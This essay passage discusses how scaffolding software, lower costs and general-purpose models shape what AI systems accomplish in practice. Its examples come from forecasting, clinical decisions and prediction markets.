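Spending on applied capability, meaning what a system gets done in a real setting with the tools, information and permissions it has there, competes with spending on intelligence. A company can wait for a better model or build better software around the one it has. According to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus has estimated that in forecasting, software that guides a model through its research is worth about nine months of progress in the models themselves. Several people in the field think the estimate is now too low. Much of that software should also help the next model, so a company can build it now and still benefit from a better model later.

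Greater intelligence can also make AI easier to apply. A hospital that wanted to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, used to buy a specialised program, connect it to patients' records and train its staff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption partly because one such program looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. AI Futures Project replies that doctors meanwhile started using chatbots without waiting for their hospitals. In one study, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A doctor can type in a treatment plan and ask what it overlooks. Because the model can interpret an ordinary question, nobody has to build a special program for each kind of decision.

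A lower price matters even when intelligence doesn't rise. Alexander asked a bot from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The bot took five minutes, cost $8, and estimated 7%. A human superforecaster he asked estimated between 5% and 10%. A team of superforecasters could take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars to research such a question, so hardly anyone would hire one. Good forecasts for $8 each could change many small decisions, although they are no better than the ones people could already buy.

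The value of a good forecast also depends on what everyone else knows. The founder of Preseen told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. The founder said the AI couldn't repeat that rate of return, which would mean making over $100 billion. It had already taken the limited easy money on Kalshi, and other people with similar AIs had started to compete for what was left.

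More intelligence does not automatically bring trust, either. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a US-China treaty to slow down AI, which people in his own movement were spending heavily to bring about. One gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. He admits that the numbers worried him, but he kept his hopes because the bots had been tested on year-ahead questions about elections and wars, not on questions as strange as this. He may have been right to discount them. A forecaster can build a record on such questions only after the outcomes are known, and greater intelligence does not make that happen sooner.
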